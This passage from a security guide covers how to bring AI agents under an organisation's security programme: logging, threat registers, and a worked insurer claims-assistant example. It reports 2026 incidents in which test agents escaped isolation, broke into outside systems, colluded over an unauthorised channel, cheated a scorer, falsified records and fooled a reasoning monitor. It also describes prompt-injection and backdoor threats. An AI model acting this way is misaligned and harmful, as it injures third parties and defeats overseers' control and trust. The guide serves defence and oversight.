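There is little public evidence on how well such checks work on staff laptops. The most detailed results come from companies that sell coding agents. OpenAI reports from preliminary experiments that its reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recorded attack it tested. Anthropic found that the equivalent checks in its products would have blocked two of three attacks. Both companies ran these tests on records of security evaluations that had gone wrong. The attacks in those records are probably easier to recognise than one odd upload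 during a day's programming.

Anthropic also says its internal use of agents had outgrown traditional access and monitoring methods. It now examines records of its coding agents' work afterwards, puts the most autonomous ones in sandboxes or behind automatic checks, and automatically reviews changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. A smaller company could start with the infrastructure code review, since many development teams already review each other's code.

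### What to log and who reads it

OWASP leaves monitoring with the customer even when a supplier hosts the model. The customer needs its own records because the supplier can log what the model received and returned, but can't see which wiki pages a search rejected or what a tool did after the model called it.

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it | First reader |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request and identity | Whether anyone asked for the action | AI team |
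| Retrieved documents, with their versions | Which page contained a hidden instruction | AI team |
| Tool calls, with their details and results | What the agent tried to do, and whether it succeeded | Security operations |
| Versions of the model and system prompt | Whether the behaviour began after a change | AI team |
| Programs run and connections made, as recorded outside the agent | Whether the agent's own record is accurate | Security operations |

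All records of a request should carry the same request number. Without it, an investigator who finds a strange email sent at 14:03 has to guess which of forty conversations produced it. The log also needs its own access limits and deletion date.

The last column matters because neither team can interpret every alert on its own. Security operations can see that a program is scanning the network but may not know whether an AI experiment is supposed to do that. The AI team knows what the experiment is for but may think a network scan is harmless. Serious alerts should go to both teams, and at least one person on duty needs the authority to stop the system without first finding its owner.

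### Harm to people outside the company

An AI system can harm outsiders as well as the company, but many scope statements leave outsiders out. IsecT's commentary, *ISO/IEC 27090*, points out that the standard covers attacks of concern to an AI system's owner but not threats to its users or to third parties. The standard also excludes attacks by AI systems on other AI systems. An ISMS tends to have the same gap because its risk assessment starts with the organisation's own information.

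OWASP defines security as preventing unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. It does not limit this to the owner's systems, so the definition covers an agent breaking into a stranger's server. But OWASP's threats begin with an attacker who manipulates the AI system, and an agent may break in somewhere without any attacker. The agent's owner would then have no entry for the break-in in their threat model, although the stranger's would include an intruder.

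A company can leave a chatbot's wrong answers to safety assessment, but an agent that can run commands also involves the security programme, which runs the network filters, sandboxes and monitoring that would stop the agent from reaching other people's systems. OpenAI and Anthropic both had to deal with this kind of harm in 2026.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability, and it relied on network isolation to contain the tests. The agents had no direct internet access, and OpenAI intended each to work alone.

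The agents got past the isolation and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. They ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

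No outsider directed the AI agents. Many had received impossible tasks, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could cheat it. A threat model that listed only criminals and hostile states as attackers would not have included these agents.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the incident. The table draws on its technical report and the accompanying summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

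| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised channel, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of July's incident response were unaware of its significance |
| 27 June | A security tool detected a scan of the research network | Responders traced it to a test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An outage led responders to evidence of a break-in with administrator rights | They took the affected service offline and revoked credentials; testing resumed on 7 July |
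| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected the two incidents the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some could have led to an earlier response. The conventional tools raised alerts, and on 27 June the responders correctly traced the activity to the company's own agents, but this seems to have reassured them. Tracing a scan to an internal test is often enough to end an investigation of ordinary software, but with an agent, someone should also ask whether the test called for a scan.

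Hugging Face's own monitoring worked better. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed that it had caught and contained the attack five days before OpenAI named its models as the source. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. When OpenAI contacted the company on 20 July about stolen credentials, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had found one of OpenAI's server names in its investigation. Those records helped establish that both companies were investigating the same attack.

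The agents also tried to falsify the records of their work. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors use. The two statements may refer to different copies of the record, and METR did not set out to check OpenAI's claims. Either way, an investigator should compare an agent's account of its actions with logs from the machine and the network, which is why the logging table includes its last row.

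Afterwards OpenAI limited outbound access to approved destinations and began running high-risk work in stronger sandboxes with two independent layers of network isolation. It had learned that blocking direct internet access is not enough when an agent can reach shared services that have their own connections. It is also adding sensors to individual machines, setting a common minimum level of monitoring across its research systems, and building a way to halt a class of tests at once.

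OpenAI's most AI-specific change is that automatic monitors now read the reasoning its models write before they act, alongside the agents' actions. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. An ordinary company could adopt this rule without new technology. The rule would have changed the decision on 27 June, when the responders had a plausible explanation but no proof that the activity was safe.

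OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That claim deserves some caution because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, and METR's review did not cover the remedies.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The tests had again relied on isolation, this time in an environment built by an outside partner, Irregular. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, they did.

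- One model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of production data, and Anthropic's later assessment adds that it deleted records.
- Another published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages to check them for malware, and the model used credentials from that system to go further.
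- A third broke into a company's web application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Neither Anthropic nor the two victims it could reach at first had noticed anything. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of the US Congress object that the earliest of these incidents went undetected for about three months and that nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. The objection is fair, because Anthropic did not begin its review until two days after OpenAI's announcement. Until then, it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the event.

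The first search also missed transcripts in which Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as serious. The January logs evidently contained enough evidence to reveal the break-in, but nobody read them for that purpose until August.

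In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which would have made them mainly a configuration problem. It has since revised that explanation. When researchers replayed parts of the malicious-package case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were reckless in pursuing their tasks.

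Isolation remains just as important after the revision. Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. But a team that had accepted the July explanation might have fixed only the configuration, and the same model could then have caused harm the next time an environment was misconfigured.

Anthropic paused its external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and set conditions for restarting them. Its partners must check that the environment is closed before each evaluation, state in the instructions which systems are off limits, and monitor every run in real time. Anthropic also built a monitor that blocks attempts to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

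In tests on the recorded incidents, Anthropic found that these live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Another set of monitors, which read models' reasoning after the event, missed the malicious-package case because the monitor treated the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation as true. A company that logs an agent's reasoning should therefore use it as a clue to what happened, and rely on network rules that apply regardless of what the agent writes.

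Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR. According to the news site The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major developers and wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious.

### Putting outsiders in the threat model

Most companies do not test AI models' hacking skills with the safeguards off. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack systems outside the test could fall to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level when they ran with Codex's normal instructions and software. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Both companies have a commercial reason to say this, but the test conditions did differ from ordinary use. A staff chatbot that only answers questions needs little new work on endpoint, network and monitoring controls.

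A coding agent needs more. Even if it would never attack anyone unprompted, a hidden instruction could direct it at another company's server, and the victim would trace the attack to the company that runs the agent. The threat model should list the outsiders each agent could reach and say what would stop it. The assumption record for a sandboxed coding agent might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
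|---|---|
| Threat and asset | The coding agent breaks into a system that belongs to someone else |
| Control | The sandbox can connect to only four listed destinations |
| Owner | Head of the network team |
| Evidence | A test from inside the sandbox, run this week, that tried to reach other destinations and failed |
| Change that reopens it | A new destination or shared service, or a new contractor running the sandbox |

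Evidence that a sandbox is closed has to come from inside it. Anthropic and Irregular both believed their environment was closed, and a connection test before the first run could have shown that it was not.

The incident plan should also name the person responsible for notifying victims. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July, but it was still trying to reach one of them when it published its account three days later.

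## Worked example of an insurer's claims assistant

The insurer in this example does not exist, and all its figures are illustrative. It holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for claims handling and its customer website. It receives 12,000 small household claims a year and uses an AI agent, the claims assistant, to deal with them:

1. A customer logs in, describes the loss and uploads a receipt.
2. The application searches an index of policy terms, guidance and past letters to customers, and adds the best passages to the prompt.
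3. A language model on a supplier's servers works out what the policy covers.
4. A fraud classifier scores the claim. The insurer's data scientists trained it on past claims, starting from a small model they had downloaded.
5. If the score is low and the claim is for €500 or less, the agent uses a payment tool to pay it. All other claims go to a human claims handler, who can pay up to €20,000.

Real insurers already use parts of this design. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that the company uses agents for food-spoilage claims in Australia, and that 95 per cent of these claims are for AUD 500 or less. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a claim that took under five minutes from filing to the final human review. According to Insurance News, seven agents check things like coverage and fraud, and a person makes the final payout decision.

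The hypothetical assistant pays small claims without human approval, so its payment limit matters more. Automatic payment is realistic, since Allianz processed 49.7 per cent of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025.

### The register of 20 threats

The insurer's AI and security teams sort the claims assistant's threats with the same test that the staff chatbot's teams used. The labels "unchanged" and "condition" mark the two kinds of handover, and threats labelled "kept" stay in the AI threat model.

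| No. | Threat | Outcome | Owner | Existing control, condition or remaining work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An attacker exploits an unpatched server | Unchanged | Patching manager | Weekly scans and updates include this server |
| 2 | An attacker exploits a flaw in the website's framework | Unchanged | Patching manager | The framework gets the same updates as on the insurer's other sites |
| 3 | A thief uses an employee's stolen password | Unchanged | Identity manager | Login requires a second proof of identity |
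| 4 | An employee loses a laptop | Unchanged | Endpoint manager | Disk encryption |
| 5 | Someone opens cloud storage to the public | Unchanged | Cloud manager | An automatic rule blocks public access in every account |
| 6 | An attacker floods the network | Unchanged | Network manager | Traffic filtering covers the claims site |
| 7 | Malware infects office computers | Unchanged | Endpoint manager | Endpoint software blocks it and isolates the machine |
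| 8 | An attacker exploits a flaw in the library that runs the classifier | Condition | Patching manager | Add the library to the inventory and retest the classifier after upgrades |
| 9 | The agent's account can do more than its task needs | Condition | Identity manager | The payment system must refuse payments above €500 from this account |
| 10 | The index ignores permissions and reveals another customer's letters | Condition | Identity manager | The search must consult the existing permission service |
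| 11 | An intruder tampers with the store of training data | Condition | Cloud manager | Only the import job may write to the store |
| 12 | A thief copies the classifier's weights | Condition | Cloud manager | Add the weights to the asset register, encrypt them and restrict the key |
| 13 | The data scientists download a poisoned model | Condition | Build manager | The build system must reject unapproved files |
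| 14 | Prompts leak from the logs | Condition | Security operations manager | Log document identifiers instead of text, and delete logs on schedule |
| 15 | The model's output carries a script | Condition | Website manager | Web pages must treat the assistant's text as untrusted |
| 16 | A customer types instructions to approve a claim (direct injection) | Kept | AI lead | Input filter and attack tests |
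| 17 | A receipt or indexed document carries such instructions (indirect injection) | Kept | AI lead | The same measures, applied to uploads and the index |
| 18 | A fraudster disguises a claim to get a low score (evasion) | Kept | Fraud-model lead | Tests with disguised claims, and human checks on a sample of paid ones |
| 19 | Someone uses the classifier's answers to learn about its training data | Kept | Fraud-model lead | Hide scores and test for leaks |
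| 20 | Someone copies the classifier by collecting its answers | Kept | Fraud-model lead | Hide scores and limit claims per customer |

A real register would be longer. OWASP's decision tree would add at least two threats, tampering with the live classifier and overuse that runs up the insurer's bill from the model supplier. Network filtering would not stop the overuse. A customer who uploads a 900-page document creates little traffic, but the insurer may pay for every page the model reads.

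### Why eight threats have conditions

The staff chatbot's team had to build its own permission check, so it kept the threat of a search index that ignores permissions in its AI threat model. The insurer can leave this threat to its existing security controls because it already runs a central service that determines which customer or handler may open each file. The search only has to check permissions against that service before it returns a passage.

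Protecting the model's weights from theft also takes more than the usual access controls. The *Critical AI Security Guidelines* suggest encrypting model files, disguising the model while it runs, or running it in a trusted execution environment. The insurer chooses encryption. A fraudster with a stolen copy could test disguised claims on it without leaving any trace in the insurer's logs, though a competitor would gain little from a classifier trained on this insurer's customers.

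OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* recommends logging the identifier and hash (a kind of checksum) of each passage the search retrieved, instead of its text. This lets an investigator find the letter that influenced a decision without exposing the letter's text to anyone who steals the log.

The script threat could get around the €500 limit. Suppose a customer hides a script in the description of a loss and the assistant repeats it in a summary for a claims handler. If the script runs in the handler's browser, it could use the handler's login to approve a payment of up to €20,000. The website manager therefore has to protect the handlers' pages as well as the customers'.

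### Why five threats stay with the AI team

Hostile instructions may come from someone other than the customer. A repair firm could use white text on an invoice to instruct the assistant to pay in full, and an honest customer would upload the invoice without noticing the text.

For direct injection, OWASP suggests first asking whether the model's supplier has done enough for its customer's purposes. The supplier may have tested mainly for offensive or dangerous answers. The insurer cares about unjustified payments, so it also needs tests in which the attacker's goal is money.

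The OWASP AI Exchange recommends checking what a high-impact action will do as well as who may request it. The insurer could use a second model from a different family to compare each proposed payment with the customer's request. That model could also make mistakes, so the insurer would still need the payment limit.

The other three kept threats concern the fraud classifier. If the assistant told customers their fraud scores, a fraudster could change one detail of a claim at a time to find out what lowers the score. The assistant therefore tells customers only whether it has paid the claim or passed it to a handler. A fraudster can still learn from each result, so the insurer also limits automatic decisions to three per policy per month.

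Suppose a fraudster needed 2,000 results to build a useful copy of the classifier. Under that limit, they would need 56 policies for a year, and their 2,000 claims would be a sixth of all the claims the insurer receives. The OWASP AI Exchange warns that rate limits may not suit fraud detection that has to answer in real time. That matters little here because an honest customer with a fourth claim can wait for a handler.

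Logging would reveal such a campaign only if somebody looked for it. The OWASP AI Exchange rates ISO/IEC 27002's logging and monitoring controls as covering the subject fully, but notes that they give no detail on AI attack patterns. The fraud-model lead therefore has to tell security operations what to look for, such as a run of nearly identical claims from new policies.

Membership inference matters because the training data includes people whose claims the insurer rejected as fraudulent. An outsider who could establish that a particular person was among them would learn something damaging about that person. OWASP considers this attack a low or negligible risk for generative models, so the insurer concentrates its tests on the classifier.

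### Three assumption records

Each of the 15 handovers needs an assumption record. The three below cover the agent's payments, the training data and the downloaded model.

| Field | Payment limit (threat 9) | Training store (threat 11) | Downloaded model (threat 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat and asset | Hostile instructions make the assistant send the insurer's money to a fraudster | An intruder adds or relabels past claims so that the classifier learns to pass a type of fraud | A tampered model makes the classifier pass any claim that contains a secret phrase |
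| Control | The payment system refuses any payment above €500 from the agent's account, and any second payment on the same claim | Only the nightly import job can write to the store; everyone else can at most read it, and any other attempt to write raises an alert | The build system compares the hash of every file in the model with an approved list and stops if one does not match |
| Owner | Identity manager | Cloud manager | Build manager |
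| Evidence | A test with the agent's account on 5 October 2026: the system accepted €500, but refused €501 and a second payment | A permissions report of 1 October 2026, and a test that day in which a data scientist tried to write, failed and set off the alert | A test on 2 October 2026: a tester changed one character in a settings file and the build stopped |
| Change that reopens it | A higher limit, even for a few days after a storm; a new payment system; another tool for the agent | A new source of data, a new account that can write, or a move to other storage | A new model or version, a new build system, or a change in who can approve files |

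The tests check refusals because a successful €400 payment would reveal nothing about the limit.

The record for the training store covers only direct changes. A fraudster could still influence the classifier by filing claims that later become training data. The fraud-model lead keeps that route under threat 18. OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats* suggests protecting the training environment more strongly than the places where staff collect and prepare data. The insurer could then check each batch for suspicious samples before training on it.

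The approved list for the downloaded model includes every file because, according to the OWASP AI Exchange, an attacker can tamper with the vocabulary, settings or code that a model needs to run, as well as its weights. The Exchange also says that a list of an AI system's components blocks nothing until the organisation builds a check that uses it, so the record names the build system. Matching hashes cannot rule out a backdoor in the publisher's own copy, so testers working on threat 18 also look for secret phrases that could trigger one.

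### What a false assumption costs

Suppose 0.5 per cent of the 12,000 claims contain hostile instructions, and the input filter misses 10 per cent of those:

- Claims with hostile instructions: 12,000 × 0.5% = 60
- Attacks that the filter misses: 60 × 10% = 6
- Yearly loss at €500 each: 6 × €500 = €3,000

The insurer might reasonably accept a loss of €3,000 a year. But suppose an administrator had created the agent's account by copying a claims handler's, the €500 limit appeared only in the system prompt, and nobody had tested it. The model normally followed the prompt, so months of ordinary payments stayed within the limit. An attacker who got the model to ignore the prompt could then take up to €20,000, and the yearly loss would be 6 × €20,000 = €120,000.

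The insurer could improve the filter or set the limit in the payment system, where no prompt can change it. The table compares the two options.

| Limit the payment system enforces | Share of attacks the filter misses | Successful attacks | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| €500 | 10% | 6 | €3,000 |
| €20,000 | 10% | 6 | €120,000 |
| €20,000 | 5% | 3 | €60,000 |
| €500 | 100% (no filter) | 60 | €30,000 |

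Halving the filter's misses would still leave a loss of €60,000. Without fixing the account, the insurer would need a filter that missed only one attack in 400 to reduce the loss to €3,000. The insurer would lose less with the €500 limit and no filter than with the better filter and the wrong limit. The filter is still useful because it reduces the loss from €30,000 to €3,000 once the limit is in place.

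The calculation assumes that each missed attack succeeds and takes the largest amount allowed. This probably overstates the loss, because the model won't follow every instruction and some fraudsters will ask for less. But the calculation may also understate the loss, because if a wording that gets past the filter spreads among fraudsters, the number of attacks and the share that succeed will rise.

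The €500 limit also depends on the rule in the assumption record that allows only one payment per claim, because without it 40 payments of €500 would total €20,000.

### A reviewer's checks

A reviewer who was not involved in the work can make five checks on the insurer's register.

1. Every threat has one owner. The register names one post for each threat, but the reviewer should also ask those people whether they know. The payment limit is a likely place for confusion because the identity manager owns it, while another team runs the payment system. Each might think the other had set the limit. Until somebody meets a condition, the AI lead still owns the threat, and the register should say so.

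2. Every assumption has evidence. The reviewer should read the evidence and ask whether it would have looked different if the control had failed. The refused payment of €501 passes this test. A screenshot of the system prompt would not.

3. The certificate covers the system. The insurer's certificate covers claims handling and the customer website, but the training data and weights are in a separate cloud account that its scope statement leaves out. The cloud manager's permissions report and test are direct evidence for the training store, so that record stands without the certificate. The reviewer should ask for equally direct evidence about the weights.

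4. Chains are split. A fraudster could steal a data scientist's password, copy the weights, find a disguise that fools the copy and then file the claim. The register divides this attack among threats 3, 12 and 18, which have three different owners. The AI lead's entry for the whole chain should include other routes, such as building a copy from collected answers, which requires neither the password nor the weights.

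5. Changes reopen the record. The reviewer should compare the insurer's change log with the last field of each record. Temporary changes are easy to miss. After a storm, managers might raise the automatic limit to €2,000 for a fortnight to clear the queue, and the OWASP AI Exchange warns that human review can weaken unnoticed under this kind of pressure. If nobody lowered the limit again, the expected loss would rise from €3,000 to €12,000 a year. The reviewer should find a new test of the limit from the day it went up and another from the day it came down.
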